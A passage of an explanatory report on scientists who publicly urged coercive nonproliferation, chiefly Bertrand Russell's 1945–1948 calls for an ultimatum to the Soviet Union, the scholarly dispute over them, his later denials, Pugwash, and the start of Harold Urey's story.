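# What happened to scientists who publicly advocated coercive nonproliferation

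## What coercive nonproliferation means

Coercive nonproliferation means keeping a dangerous technology from others through force, the threat of force, an enforced ban or a monopoly, rather than through voluntary agreement alone. Since 1945, a number of prominent scientists have argued for it, first to control atomic bombs and later missiles, risky biology and artificial intelligence. Their proposals differed more than the usual labels suggest. How the advocacy affected their standing, and whether it influenced later arms control, depends a good deal on what each of them proposed.

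### The years of the atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more in August. No other country had the bomb until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. During this period, which historians call the atomic monopoly, the Soviet Union could not have answered an American attack by dropping atomic bombs on American cities. States have fought wars to hold down rising neighbors since ancient times, and Thucydides explained the war between Athens and Sparta that way. But the stronger side had seldom seen so clearly what it was about to lose and roughly when.

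In June 1945, before the first test, a committee of scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program, estimated how long the American lead would last. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) said other nations would need three or four years to overcome the head start and eight to ten to draw level, and that neither secrecy nor control of uranium ore would stop them. The following year, the physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe wrote that almost any industrial country could start making bombs in about five years without stealing anything, a prediction that Time's *World War III Preview* (1946) reported to a general readership. Time also reported that the chemist Irving Langmuir, who had visited the Soviet Union, thought the Russians might need only three. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of 1946, an American plan for international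 control (placing dangerous technical work under an authority above individual states), also assumed that the monopoly could not last, and expected a profoundly different situation within five to twenty years.

General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, gave a longer estimate. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, quotes him telling senators in November 1945 that the Soviets would probably need fifteen to twenty years if they worked in complete secrecy. Groves knew, as most of the physicists did not, that his organization had secured 97 percent of the world's known uranium. He also had a low opinion of Soviet engineers, and he did not account for Stalin's ability to push an exhausted economy toward the bomb regardless of the harm to civilians. Gordin found that people who predicted in 1945 that the Soviets would have a bomb in five years were still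 saying "five years" in 1947 and 1949. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) recounts that on 24 August 1949 the CIA repeated its view that mid-1953 was the most probable date, five days before the Soviet test.

The United States also had few atomic bombs during its monopoly, and few bombers that could carry them. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study by Karl Mueller and colleagues for the US Air Force, includes the historian David Alan Rosenberg's count of the American stockpile: two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, thirteen in July 1947 and fifty in July 1948. In December 1946 only thirty bombers could carry them, and those could have reached many Soviet targets only on one-way flights. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the planned atomic offensive would cause six to eight million casualties and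 cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee thought the offensive would still not bring surrender by itself or seriously slow the Soviet army's advance into Western Europe. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both rejected preventive war.

### Preventive and pre-emptive

A state that launches a pre-emptive strike believes its enemy is about to attack. A state that starts a preventive war expects a rival to become more dangerous later, though no attack is imminent. RAND's analysts wrote that the pre-emptor wants to strike first rather than second, while the preventive attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later. The political scientist Scott Silverstone, in the Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War*, called preventive war "simply about fear of the future."

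Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 is the textbook case of a pre-emptive attack. Its bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, and so was the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Pre-emptive wars are rare. The political scientist Dan Reiter found three since 1815, but according to RAND, most analysts see a preventive motive in eight wars between great powers since 1792. The Soviet Union had no atomic bomb before August 1949, so there was no Soviet atomic attack to pre-empt, and every proposal before then to attack the country to stop it from arming was preventive.

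Public debate uses "preemption" and "prevention" loosely. President George W. Bush described the 2003 invasion of Iraq as "preemption", and his critics called it preventive war. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a University of Maryland study for the Pentagon, traces the quarrel to morals more than to analysis. "Preemption" suggests that war was coming anyway, so nobody is much to blame, while "preventive war" suggests that someone chose war when peace was still possible. Under international law, a preemptive attack can count as self-defense, but a preventive one usually cannot. Advocates of an attack therefore have a motive to call it preemptive. The strategist Colin Gray adds a third category, precautionary war, which a state wages on only a suspicion that a threat might one day emerge.

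### Four proposals

An advocate of unconditional preventive war wants to attack the rival while it is still weak, without first making demands. General Orvil Anderson, who commanded the US Air Force's Air University, told a newspaper in 1950 that he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week" if ordered to. Truman had the Air Force relieve him of his post.

A conditional threat is an ultimatum to accept controls or be attacked, so the rival can avoid war by giving way. RAND's analysts distinguish people who argued for such threats, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, from those who wanted war outright. They also note that arguments for threats frequently concluded that if the pressure led to war, it was better to fight before the Soviets had the bomb. The distinction therefore depends heavily on how likely the speaker thought the rival was to yield, since an ultimatum its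 author expects to be refused is hard to tell from a plan for war.

A much smaller option is to strike a single site, destroying a reactor, a laboratory or a missile and leaving the government and its army alone, as Israel did at Osirak in 1981. The result may not last. After the strike, Iraq worked to make its program harder to hit, and RAND judges that to remove a state's nuclear threat for good, an attacker will generally have to replace the regime that chose to build the weapons.

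A monopoly reserves the technology for one owner, and a ban forbids it to everyone. When either is backed by punishment, violators face penalties, but the arrangement does not begin with an attack. Groves thought in January 1946 that the only acceptable outcomes were an enforceable world agreement outlawing atomic weapons or exclusive supremacy for the United States and its allies. The Baruch Plan of the same year, an American offer to put atomic energy under a world authority, included penalties for violations. Punishment separates such schemes from an ordinary treaty, which states join by choice and may break with little consequence beyond embarrassment.

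In practice, one proposal can lead to another. If a state defies the ban, the enforcers must issue an ultimatum or give up, and a raid on one building can start the general war its planners hoped to avoid.

### The arithmetic of prevention

The usual argument for prevention compares expected losses. The American judge Richard Posner made it openly in a 2004 blog post, which Crooked Timber's *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold* (2004) quoted with disbelief. He supposed that an adversary has a 0.5 probability of attacking after a military build-up, and that the attack would inflict a loss of 100 on the victim. The expected loss is then 50, so a war today that removes the danger seems worthwhile if it inflicts a loss of less than 50.

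Let W be the harm from a war now, L the harm from a later war, and q the chance that the later war comes if nobody acts. Attacking causes harm W for certain and waiting causes qL on average, so attacking is better only when W is less than qL.

The outcome of a threat also depends on the probability c that the rival accepts the terms. If acceptance ends the danger without loss, and the threatener attacks after a refusal, with a loss of W, the expected loss from threatening is (1 − c)W. Threatening is then better than waiting only when (1 − c)W is less than qL.

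The figures in this table are invented. They set W at 1, L at 10 and c at 0.5.

| Course | Expected cost | With the invented figures | Beats waiting when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | qL | 10q | |
| Attack now | W | 1 | q is above 0.1 |
| Threaten, and attack if refused | (1 − c)W | 0.5 | q is above 0.05 |

Someone who believes these figures and puts the chance of a later war at 7 percent should threaten but not attack. Whenever there is any chance that the other side will accept the demand, (1 − c)W is smaller than W, so the threat has a lower expected loss than the attack. This may help explain how people who recoiled from preventive war could still talk themselves into an ultimatum.

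Political scientists describe the motive in much the same terms. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Levy argued that its strength depends on, among other things, how fast leaders expect their military position to decline, how far behind they expect to fall, and how likely they think a later war is. Rapid decline and a wide gap increase L, and the perceived likelihood of a later war is q.

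The calculation leaves out a lot. It assumes that a threatener attacks if the target refuses, but many would back down. Suppose the threatener backs down and the dispute has raised the chance of a later war above q. With c at 0.5, bluffing is worse than waiting if that chance is more than double q. Backing down will probably also make the government's next threat less effective, which means a smaller c.

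The calculation also assumes that an attack ends the danger. If a chance r of the later war remains, the expected loss from attacking is W + rL, and the condition becomes W < (q − r)L. With the invented figures, the attack has to lower the chance of a later war by more than ten percentage points. There were reasons to doubt that it would. The Harmon committee expected atomic bombing to unify the Soviet people and increase their will to fight, and RAND's analysts think a preventive attack on one state will probably make some others want nuclear weapons more. If the attack spurs the rival on so much that r exceeds q, the attacker is worse off even if W is zero. The remaining risk matters especially for a strike on a single site, where W is small but r may be barely lower than q.

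Nobody can measure q. RAND separates two sources of doubt: poor intelligence about the rival's plans, and the fact that the rival may not yet have decided anything. Better spying helps only with the first. Uncertainty about q matters more as L grows, because when the feared loss is enormous, a tiny probability is enough to justify a war. Healy (2004), in *Invading the Moon*, printed a parody that multiplies the minuscule chance of an attack by moon men by the loss from human extinction, and so makes a case for striking the moon. Scholars have used more careful versions of this calculation. The law professors Eric Posner and Alan Sykes (2005), in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, modeled the decision to use force against "rogue" states and concluded that, under certain conditions, it may be proper to widen the legal exception for self-defense. Even if q were known to be 0.2, the invented figures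 would favor attack, although in four cases out of five the war would have prevented nothing.

It is also hard to check afterwards whether there was a threat, because an attack that heads it off may destroy the evidence, as the Office of Net Assessment's study observes. When a government follows their advice, scientists can therefore seldom show that war would otherwise have come, and they look foolish if it ignores them and no war comes, even if the risk was real.

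Last, W depends on whose losses it counts. Richard Posner weighed costs and benefits to the nation that goes to war, so his W leaves out the six to eight million casualties in the Harmon report. An advocate who adds them is weighing the killing of people who have attacked nobody against a probability, and many reject that step outright. RAND's analysts found that revulsion at the idea of preventive war figured more prominently among its American opponents than its likely costs did. Henry Stimson, who had been Secretary of War until 1945, called the proposal "worse than nonsense."

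### Judging what advocacy cost

To find out what happened to a scientist who argued for coercion, one has to know which of the four proposals the scientist made, what conditions were attached, and whether the audience was newspaper readers, a congressional committee, or officials with security clearances. Colleagues can hardly punish a remark that stays secret for thirty years, and the public can easily remember a conditional threat as a call for war.

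This report also distinguishes between credibility, influence and the effect on arms control. Credibility is how far peers, officials and the public still trust a person's judgment. Influence is access to decisions and some visible effect on them. A scientist can lose credibility with colleagues and still have influence with a president, or keep everyone's respect and change nothing. General Anderson had a command that his superiors could take away, but a professor usually has none, so any damage has to show elsewhere. The effect on arms control is separate because parts of a rejected proposal can appear in a later treaty.

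This report uses "scientist" loosely to include Russell, who was a mathematician before he was a public philosopher; William Perry and Ashton Carter, who trained in mathematics and physics and became US secretaries of defense; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher without a degree.

The well-known cases are also a biased sample. People remember Russell's remarks because he was already famous. The military historian Gentile found that the idea of preventive war was widespread among American planners after 1945, but that leaders were often cryptic in advocating it because striking first offended a national ideal. Many who held the view must have left little record of it, and some who suffered for voicing it may have been too obscure for anyone to write about. If a scientist ran into trouble after calling for force, that also doesn't prove the call caused it, because opponents of force met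 resistance too. When the Franck committee urged the government in 1945 not to use the bomb on Japan without warning, military censors inked out sentences in every copy of its report.

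## Bertrand Russell and the threat of war against the Soviet Union

In 1945 Bertrand Russell was seventy-three, an earl with a seat in the House of Lords, and the best-known philosopher in Britain. He had helped to found modern logic and had gone to prison in 1918 for writing against the First World War. He had long thought that a few wars were justified, and he had supported the one against Hitler, though many people took him for a pacifist. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, calls his position non-absolute pacifism. Russell had also disliked the Soviet government since visiting the country in 1920. By 1945 he believed that only a world government that controlled the strongest weapons could prevent an atomic war, and he saw the Soviet leaders as the main obstacle to it.

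Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, counted more than a dozen of Russell's speeches and articles from 1945 to 1948 on Russia and war. Scholars still disagree about whether he advocated preventive war in them. Much of the dispute is over exact words and dates, both of which Russell later got wrong.

### What he proposed

On 1 September 1945, less than a month after Hiroshima, Russell wrote to his friend Gamel Brenan that the world could be saved only if America made war on Russia within two years and set up a world empire by means of the atomic bomb. He called this unconditional preventive war "a thing which I should not dream of advocating" and predicted that it would not happen.

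Seven weeks later, on 20 October, the British popular magazine *Cavalcade* published his article "Humanity's Last Chance". Russell proposed a confederation of states with overwhelming force and set four conditions under which it could justly go to war. A state must have refused to join despite peaceful persuasion, the war must be winnable without complete exhaustion, the confederation must be democratic, and the aim must be a system that makes war less likely. If the Soviet Union still refused to join after time for reflection, he wrote, all four conditions would hold, and "a casus belli would not be difficult to find." The phrase suggests that he was ready to look for an event that would justify war.

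Russell admitted that the confederation was utopian, because the United States would have to surrender sovereignty too. Near the end of the article, he suggested that America might instead keep its monopoly for the time being and protect any country that allied with it and agreed not to make atomic bombs. Perkins says other commentators have missed this milder proposal.

By 1947 the Soviet Union had refused the Baruch Plan, and Russell was mainly demanding that it accept similar control of atomic energy. On 3 December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society in London that the West could form an alliance strong enough to say to Russia, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you." He tended to think that Russia would acquiesce. If it did not, and war came soon, he thought the world might survive and end up with a single government.

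In February 1948 communists seized power in Czechoslovakia. That May Russell wrote a letter, which stayed private for six years, to Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in Berkeley. He said that a war would leave Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries" but would still be worthwhile. "Communism must be wiped out, and world government must be established," he wrote, and "I do not think the Russians will yield without war," though he hoped he was wrong. He was not asking for an immediate attack, since he also said it would be an immeasurable boon if waiting made the West able to defend its existing lines in Germany and Italy.

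On 20 November 1948 Russell spoke at Westminster School in London, at a conference of the New Commonwealth, a society that campaigned for an international police force. He advised strengthening the Western alliance as fast as possible and hoping the Russians would see that they could not make war successfully. He added that the alliance would have to "impose itself upon the whole world". Someone then asked what chance Britain would have of surviving another war. The stenographer, writing in the third person, recorded that Russell saw three alternatives "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in": war before Russia had atomic bombs, ending fairly swiftly in a Western victory; war after Russia had them, ending in a Western victory with frightful carnage; or Western submission. He dismissed submission as unthinkable and thought the choice between the two wars was clear.

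### Was it preventive war?

The philosopher Perkins distinguishes three positions that people have confused. The first is that the West should simply make war on the Soviet Union, now or soon. The second is that the West should threaten war unless the Soviets accept international controls, and carry out the threat if they refuse, but that they will probably accept. The third supports the same ultimatum but expects the Soviets to refuse. Perkins argues that Russell never called for unconditional war. From 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly called for a threat that he expected to succeed, and only in the letter to Marseille did he endorse one that he expected to fail. Perkins thinks the expectation matters morally, because someone who expects the Soviets to give way is not recommending something he believes will lead to war.

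Blitz, also a philosopher, objects to calling any of Russell's public statements advocacy of preventive war. He argues that advocating something means making it one's goal, whereas a threat is a means to some other goal. A policeman who warns a suspect about the death penalty wants a confession, but a prosecutor who asks the court for that penalty after the verdict wants an execution. Blitz compares Russell to the policeman because Russell wanted Soviet agreement. He contrasts him with the mathematician John von Neumann, whose reported remark about bombing the Soviet Union offered it no terms.

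Blitz first summarized Russell's policy as recommending that the West "conditionally threaten war" if Russia rejected control. Perkins replied in *Russell and Preventive War* that this makes it sound as if the worst the Soviets had to fear was another threat. In *Reply to Ray Perkins on Russell's Conditional Threat of War*, Blitz then dropped "conditionally" but kept "threaten", arguing that a government should deliberate again after the refusal before it goes to war. That rule is sensible, but Russell did not include it when he told the Royal Empire Society in 1947 that refusal would mean war.

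The philosopher Douglas Lackey had judged Russell more harshly than Perkins and Blitz later did. His *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* (1984) called the *Cavalcade* article "a fairly straightforward call for preventive nuclear war". He argued that the ultimatum required the Soviet Union to give up its sovereignty, and that threatening war with such a condition is hardly different from threatening it with none. Perkins answered that Russell wanted the Soviets to give up only the right to arm and make war, and would have let them keep socialism.

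Lackey (1996), in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, objected to the moral weight that Perkins gave to expectations. A killer who resolves to murder the next girl he meets in a pink polka-dot dress, he argued, is no less wicked for thinking such dresses rare. He added that if probabilities matter at all, the real ones matter. A person who proposes to threaten a nuclear attack has a duty to find out what they are, but Russell had very little idea how Stalin would react.

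Lackey also doubted that anyone could have made the threat without great danger. Stalin would have yielded only if he believed it, and he would probably have believed it only if President Truman had publicly and irrevocably committed himself to carrying it out. The threat would therefore have been either a failed bluff or a commitment to mass killing. This is a strong objection to the policy, but it doesn't show that Russell wanted a war, and Perkins could fairly say that people judge an adviser partly by what he honestly expected.

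What did Russell expect? Perkins and Blitz between them quote enough to compare his estimates over four years.

| Date | Where | Did he want an ultimatum? | Would Moscow yield? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1945 | *Cavalcade* | Yes | Possibly, after hesitation |
| November 1945 | House of Lords | No | Yes, if someone put the case convincingly |
| 1947 | New Commonwealth speech | Yes | "Highly probable" |
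| 24 November 1947 | Private letter to Einstein | He wanted to frighten Russia | Hope of peace "a slender one" |
| 3 December 1947 | Royal Empire Society | Yes | Inclined to think so |
| March 1948 | *The New Leader* | Yes | "No opinion" |
| April 1948 | *Horizon* | No, only Western rearmament | Doubtful, and he expected a war |
| May 1948 | Private letter to Marseille | Yes | No |
| June 1948 | *Dagens Nyheter*, Sweden | No, only an invitation | Refusal "all too likely" |
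| November 1948 | Westminster School | Not openly | He did not say |
| September 1949 | *The New Leader* | Yes, "to the point of war, if necessary" | He expected Russia to become more amenable |

In public, Russell called for an ultimatum when he thought it might work or declined to predict whether it would, and he stopped once he said he expected a refusal. That supports Perkins's account of the public record, but the private letters fit it less well. Perkins treats the letter to Marseille as the only exception and mentions the letter to Einstein in a footnote as a sign of growing doubt. But Russell told Einstein that even frightening Russia offered only a slender hope, and nine days later he told an audience that Russia would probably acquiesce. He seems to have been more hopeful in public than in private, and Perkins's defense of him depends on his public hopefulness being sincere.

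A threat becomes steadily more like a plan for war as the chance of acceptance shrinks, with no sudden change at one half. The *Cavalcade* article is hard to place on this scale because Russell gave no odds in it.

Russell was also wrong to expect that the war he was prepared to risk would be short. When a member of the Westminster audience asked why he expected this, he answered that people who knew had told him so. The Americans had only about fifty atomic bombs that year, and Lackey adds that on a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, none of their bombers completed its mission as planned. Lackey suspects that the ultimatum alone might have brought the Soviet army into Western Europe. Russell could not have known the size of the stockpile, which was a closely guarded secret, but he could have allowed for that uncertainty.

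### What a schoolboy remembered

Nigel Lawson, later Chancellor of the Exchequer, heard the talk as a pupil at Westminster School. Half a century later he wrote to *The Economist* that Russell had "advocated a pre-emptive nuclear strike on strictly humanitarian grounds". Nicholas Griffin, the editor of Russell's letters, replied that Lawson had forgotten the condition about Russian policy. Lawson responded that Russell had expected the policy to continue, so the condition made no difference. Griffin answered that Russell had supported containment backed by a threat of war, which was not the same as advocating a nuclear attack.

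Griffin is right about the transcript. In the body of the talk, Russell recommended building up the alliance. He gave the three alternatives later, when asked about Britain's chances of survival. The stenographer recorded the condition, and Russell italicized it when he corrected the typescript for publication. "Pre-emptive" was also the wrong word, because no Soviet attack was imminent.

Lawson's retort still has some force. In *Horizon* that April, Russell had written that he expected a war, and he had ranked an early war ending in American victory just below an agreement to partition the world. A listener who knew that could easily conclude that he wanted the war to come early. Blitz points out that the three alternatives leave out a fourth, in which Soviet policy changed and there was no war. Russell had mentioned that hope earlier in the talk, but the audience would have remembered the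 vivid answer he gave at the end.

### Einstein's plan and Kennan's warning

Albert Einstein shared most of Russell's premises. He was a socialist who opposed the Soviet dictatorship, he thought some wars justified, and he believed that only a world authority could prevent atomic war. In the *Atlantic Monthly* of November 1947 he proposed inviting the Russians to join such an authority and setting it up without them if they declined. Its founders would build it "with the final objective of obtaining Russian adherence". His proposal included no ultimatum and no deadline for joining.

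Blitz explains the difference partly by how the two men saw the enemy. Einstein would accept war only against a power bent on destroying life itself, as the Nazis had been, while Russell would accept it against a power that threatened to destroy civilization. Russell also thought that leaving the Soviet Union out of an international authority would leave the main problem unsolved. Blitz agrees, noting that states had accepted the League of Nations and the United Nations only after great wars. The authority Einstein proposed might well have become just another anti-Soviet alliance. But his plan could fail without killing anyone, and he could repeat the offer the following year if the Russians refused, whereas Russell's plan allowed only one refusal before war.

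The American diplomat George Kennan had given a reason to expect that refusal in his 1947 article on containing Soviet power, where he warned that "tactless and threatening gestures" could leave the Kremlin unable to yield, even when common sense called for it. If Kennan was right, a public ultimatum would have made Soviet acceptance less likely. Blitz defends Russell on most points but regards his failure to answer Kennan as a weakness.

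### Headlines, honors and denials

The day after the Westminster talk, *The Observer* ran the front-page headline "Fight Before Russia Finds Atom Bomb". The communist *Daily Worker* followed with "Earl Russell Calls for Atom War". *Reynolds News*, a left-wing Sunday paper, called his ideas worthy only of a "caveman" and printed a sentence in which he supposedly said that the West must either fight Russia before it had the bomb or lie down and be governed. Blitz found no such sentence in the transcript, but two later biographers, Caroline Moorehead and Ray Monk, quoted it as genuine. The invented sentence omitted the possibility of a later war, and so lost the comparison Russell was making.

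Russell protested within days. "I did not, as has been reported, urge immediate war with Russia," he wrote to *The Observer*, adding that the democracies should be ready to use force and should make this clear. The denial was accurate, and he spent years repeating it, but he lost friends on the left over the story. At some point he felt obliged to resign as honorary president of the Cambridge Labour Club. In 1950 a *New Statesman* columnist wrote that Russell had thought it "good morals and good politics" to start bombing Moscow, and the magazine printed Russell's reply only after his lawyer pressed it to. In the reply, printed in April 1951, Russell admitted that around the time of the Baruch Plan he had hoped threats might bring the Russians to agree. He complained that men he might have worked with had chosen to treat him as an enemy.

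The British establishment treated him differently. During the Berlin airlift of 1948 and 1949, the Foreign Office invited him to the city to help persuade Berliners to resist Soviet pressure. A month after the headlines, he began the BBC's first Reith Lectures, a new annual series by a leading thinker. The king gave him the Order of Merit, one of the highest British honors, in 1949, and he won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1950. The Foreign Office also subsidized the series in which he published several anti-communist booklets. He didn't receive the prize or the Order for advocating threats against Russia, and the BBC had probably booked him before the Westminster talk, but the controversy plainly didn't disqualify him. Bone, in *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*, thinks his hard line helped make him respectable enough for the Foreign Office.

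Russell kept the trust of officials, but there is no sign that he influenced what they did. No Western government sent the ultimatum, and Lackey was glad that they ignored Russell. In his Nobel Prize speech, Russell joked that anyone "found advocating a preventive war" should spend two hours a day with mechanical sharks, so he evidently did not think the description fitted him.

In 1953 Russell told *The Nation* that the story of his support for preventive atomic war was "a Communist invention". He referred readers to his 1951 letter, so he was probably denying only that he had urged unconditional war. In August 1954 he argued in the *Saturday Review* that war had become incompatible with human survival. Marseille sent the magazine Russell's 1948 letter, which it printed that October under the heading "1948 Russell vs. 1954 Russell". Russell replied that he had thought the Russians might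 give in to a threat, which was the opposite of what he had written to Marseille.

In March 1959 John Freeman asked Russell on BBC television whether he had advocated preventive war against Soviet Russia. "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it," Russell said. He had wanted great pressure on Russia to accept the Baruch Plan and had thought it would probably yield, but he added that nobody could make such a threat without being ready to carry it out. A reader of *The Listener* compared this with his 1953 denial. Russell replied that in 1953 he had completely forgotten ever favoring such threats. That is hard to believe, since he had admitted doing so in print only two years before the denial.

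After that, his accounts became less accurate. In the 1960s he told correspondents that he had made the proposal only in private, although he had made it in speeches and magazine articles on both sides of the Atlantic. In the third volume of his autobiography, published in 1969, he mentioned just two occasions, both in 1948, and again said he had thought Russia very likely to yield.

Ronald Clark concluded that Russell's denials were an attempt to hide his warlike years, and Monk that they were meant to protect his standing with the Labour Party. Perkins suspects a mixture of bad memory and embarrassment about the letter to Marseille, which could have harmed him as a leader of the peace movement. Blitz thinks that Russell, worn down by years of the same question, stopped bothering to distinguish between threatening war and urging it. That would explain his confused statements in 1959, but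 not his claim that he had never urged a threat in public. He made that claim to people who could have checked it in a library, which perhaps suggests confusion more than dishonesty. The denials did more lasting damage to his reputation among scholars than the ultimatum had done among officials.

### The hydrogen bomb changes the sum

The Soviet test of 1949 made the ultimatum impractical, but Russell did not immediately begin campaigning against nuclear weapons. In March 1950 he still preferred war to Soviet domination of the world. The hydrogen bomb changed his mind, and Stalin's death in 1953 helped. At Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and its fallout fell on a Japanese fishing boat. Russell discussed the new weapon that April on BBC television, where he met the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who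 had worked on the American bomb project. Rotblat later worked out that the Bikini bomb was far dirtier than officials had let the public believe, and kept Russell informed.

Russell's objection to such a war was practical. He wrote in 1954 that warfare had always been as wicked as people knew how to make it, but that now neither side could win in any substantial sense. He had once compared a small war soon with a vast war later and preferred the small one. After Bikini, a small war was no longer an option. His reasoning was the same and only his estimate of the destruction had changed, so in that respect he changed his mind less than people thought. Bone also shows that the change was slow. In September 1954 Russell still opposed any slackening in Western rearmament, and in an unpublished note of December 1955 he credited the nuclear weapons on both sides with preserving peace.

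By 1959 Russell was attacking the kind of threat he had once recommended. In 1947 he had assumed that a war would wreck only one side. In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* he compared the brinkmanship of both governments to Chicken, a game in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses face. Each does best by holding firm while the other swerves, but if both hold firm, both die. Lackey could find no earlier use of the comparison in writing on nuclear strategy, and hundreds of game theorists have since worked on it.

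### Working with communists

Russell broadcast a warning called "Man's Peril" on BBC radio on 23 December 1954. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French communist physicist and Nobel laureate in chemistry, was among those who wrote to him. Joliot-Curie wanted an international conference of scientists, but Russell preferred a short statement by a few eminent people of differing politics. Einstein agreed to sign it. On 18 April 1955 Russell learned from the captain of his plane to Paris that Einstein had died, then found Einstein's signed letter waiting at his hotel. Russell published the Russell-Einstein Manifesto on 9 July. It had eleven signatories and called on scientists of both blocs to meet and on governments to renounce war.

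Russell's earlier calls to threaten the Soviet Union with war do not appear to have badly damaged his relations with communists. Communist writers had attacked him in the 1940s as a tool of American imperialism, and Joliot-Curie had good reason to remember this. But Joliot-Curie approached Russell himself, bargained hard over the wording of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto and signed it. Although Russell distrusted the idea of renouncing nuclear weapons, he accepted a passage welcoming it in order, as he told another signatory, "to conciliate Communist opinion". In June 1955 he sent a speech to a peace assembly in Helsinki that communists had largely organized, and the organizers had it read out.

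Most of the refusals that Bone describes came from people who disliked communists. The American chemist Harold Urey objected to including communists from democratic countries on the list. The Swedish physicist Manne Siegbahn complained that the eastern side misused peace resolutions, and the German chemist Otto Hahn thought that so many communist and Eastern names would harm a similar appeal of his own. The Soviet, Chinese and Indian scientists whom Russell invited did not sign either, and Rotblat (1998), in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement*, cites only "various reasons". The threats of war may have been among them, but nobody has produced a letter that shows this.

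Bone argues that Russell's decades of opposition to the Soviet Union gave him "a useful layer of protection" against critics on the right, at a time when Westerners who talked to Soviet scientists risked being called communist sympathizers. But the American philosopher Sidney Hook still told him that communists were using him in their political war against the United States.

The first conference took place in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton had a house and offered to pay for the meeting. The organizers had planned to hold it in New Delhi but changed the location after the Suez and Hungarian crises of 1956. Twenty-two scientists came from ten countries, three of them from the Soviet Union. Rotblat had thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement. In *The early days of Pugwash*, published in Physics Today, he wrote that such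 contact with Soviet scientists had been impossible under Stalin, and he credited Russell with starting the movement. Russell was too ill to travel and sent a recorded message. He chaired the committee that organized the later conferences, which were named after the village.

### What Pugwash gave to the treaties

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Lord Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British Cabinet who took part in the negotiations, said nearly thirty years later that pressure from Pugwash "played a real part in pushing us along", and that the treaty had helped to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons at the time. His account is the best evidence available because he was in the talks and did not belong to the group claiming the credit, though he was recalling events from long before.

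British Pugwash (2025) makes a more specific but weaker claim, that the treaty was signed partly because of a 1962 meeting where American and Soviet scientists developed the "black box" idea. These were sealed instruments that would record seismic activity remotely. Rethinking Security's *Pugwash dialogue across divides* (2025) makes the same claim in nearly the same sentences, so the two count as one source. Seismic instruments were needed mainly to detect underground explosions, which the treaty did not cover.

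The 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground tests because the scientists and governments could not agree about detection. According to an account of the talks in Physics Today, the official experts read the same data along national lines. The Americans stressed the limits of monitoring, while the Soviets insisted that it would work. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* adds that American opponents exaggerated how well the Soviets could muffle a blast in a deep cavern, while the Soviets feared the inspections that Washington demanded. The black box did not settle the matter in time. Pugwash mostly gave the negotiators in 1963 a channel for talking and some pressure to finish.

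The public also applied pressure. Von Hippel (2025) argues in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged, and his first example is the 1963 treaty. Rotblat had helped to alarm the public two years before the first conference met, when he published his paper on fallout from the Bikini test against the wishes of the British government.

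The evidence is weaker for Pugwash's influence on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. British Pugwash says the movement contributed to drafting the treaty, and Rotblat lists it among the agreements that Pugwash worked toward. But he concedes that several organizations did the preparatory work and that it is difficult to assess how much credit each deserves. Kraft (2018) judges that Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may have influenced policy directly. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

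Russell was less impressed with the scientists. In a 1961 speech quoted in Lenz's *Pugwash and Russell's Legacy* (1996), he said they "might just as well have stayed quietly at home" because the world respected them only as "merchants of death". He had come to put his faith in mass protest and gave most of his time to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, of which he was the first president. When he spoke at the 1962 Pugwash conference in London, he expected the audience to hiss him because his protests had made him disreputable again. Instead, everyone except the government's science minister stood and applauded.

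## Harold Urey's three alternatives

In June 1946 Harold Urey, the chemist who in 1955 objected to some of the communists on Russell's list, went on American radio and named an immediate attack as one of three ways to deal with the atomic bomb. By August strangers were accusing him of contemplating the conquest of the world. Politicians attacked him on and off for years afterward, but for other things he had said and done.

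### A frightened man

Urey grew up poor on Indiana farms, in the Church of the Brethren, a small denomination in which the men of his family traditionally became ministers. He won the 1934 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen. During the war he ran the Columbia University laboratory that worked on separating uranium isotopes for the bomb. The army's deadlines and quarrels with his own staff brought him close to a nervous breakdown, according to "Harold C. Urey," an article in the history of science magazine *Distillations*. The fullest account of his story, the historian Matthew Shindell's *The Life and Science of Harold C. Urey* (2019), says that Urey was not among the scientists who opposed using the bomb, but that its uncontrolled presence in the world afterwards made him very anxious.

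Urey moved to the University of Chicago and set his research aside to campaign. In late 1945 the atomic scientists had formed a lobby, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists, which hired a press agent and gained 2,500 dues-paying members in its first year. In May 1946 Einstein became chairman of a second group, the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists. It raised money for public education, and Urey, its vice-chairman, toured the country giving speeches. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946) reported that the committee opened a campaign that November to raise $1,000,000.

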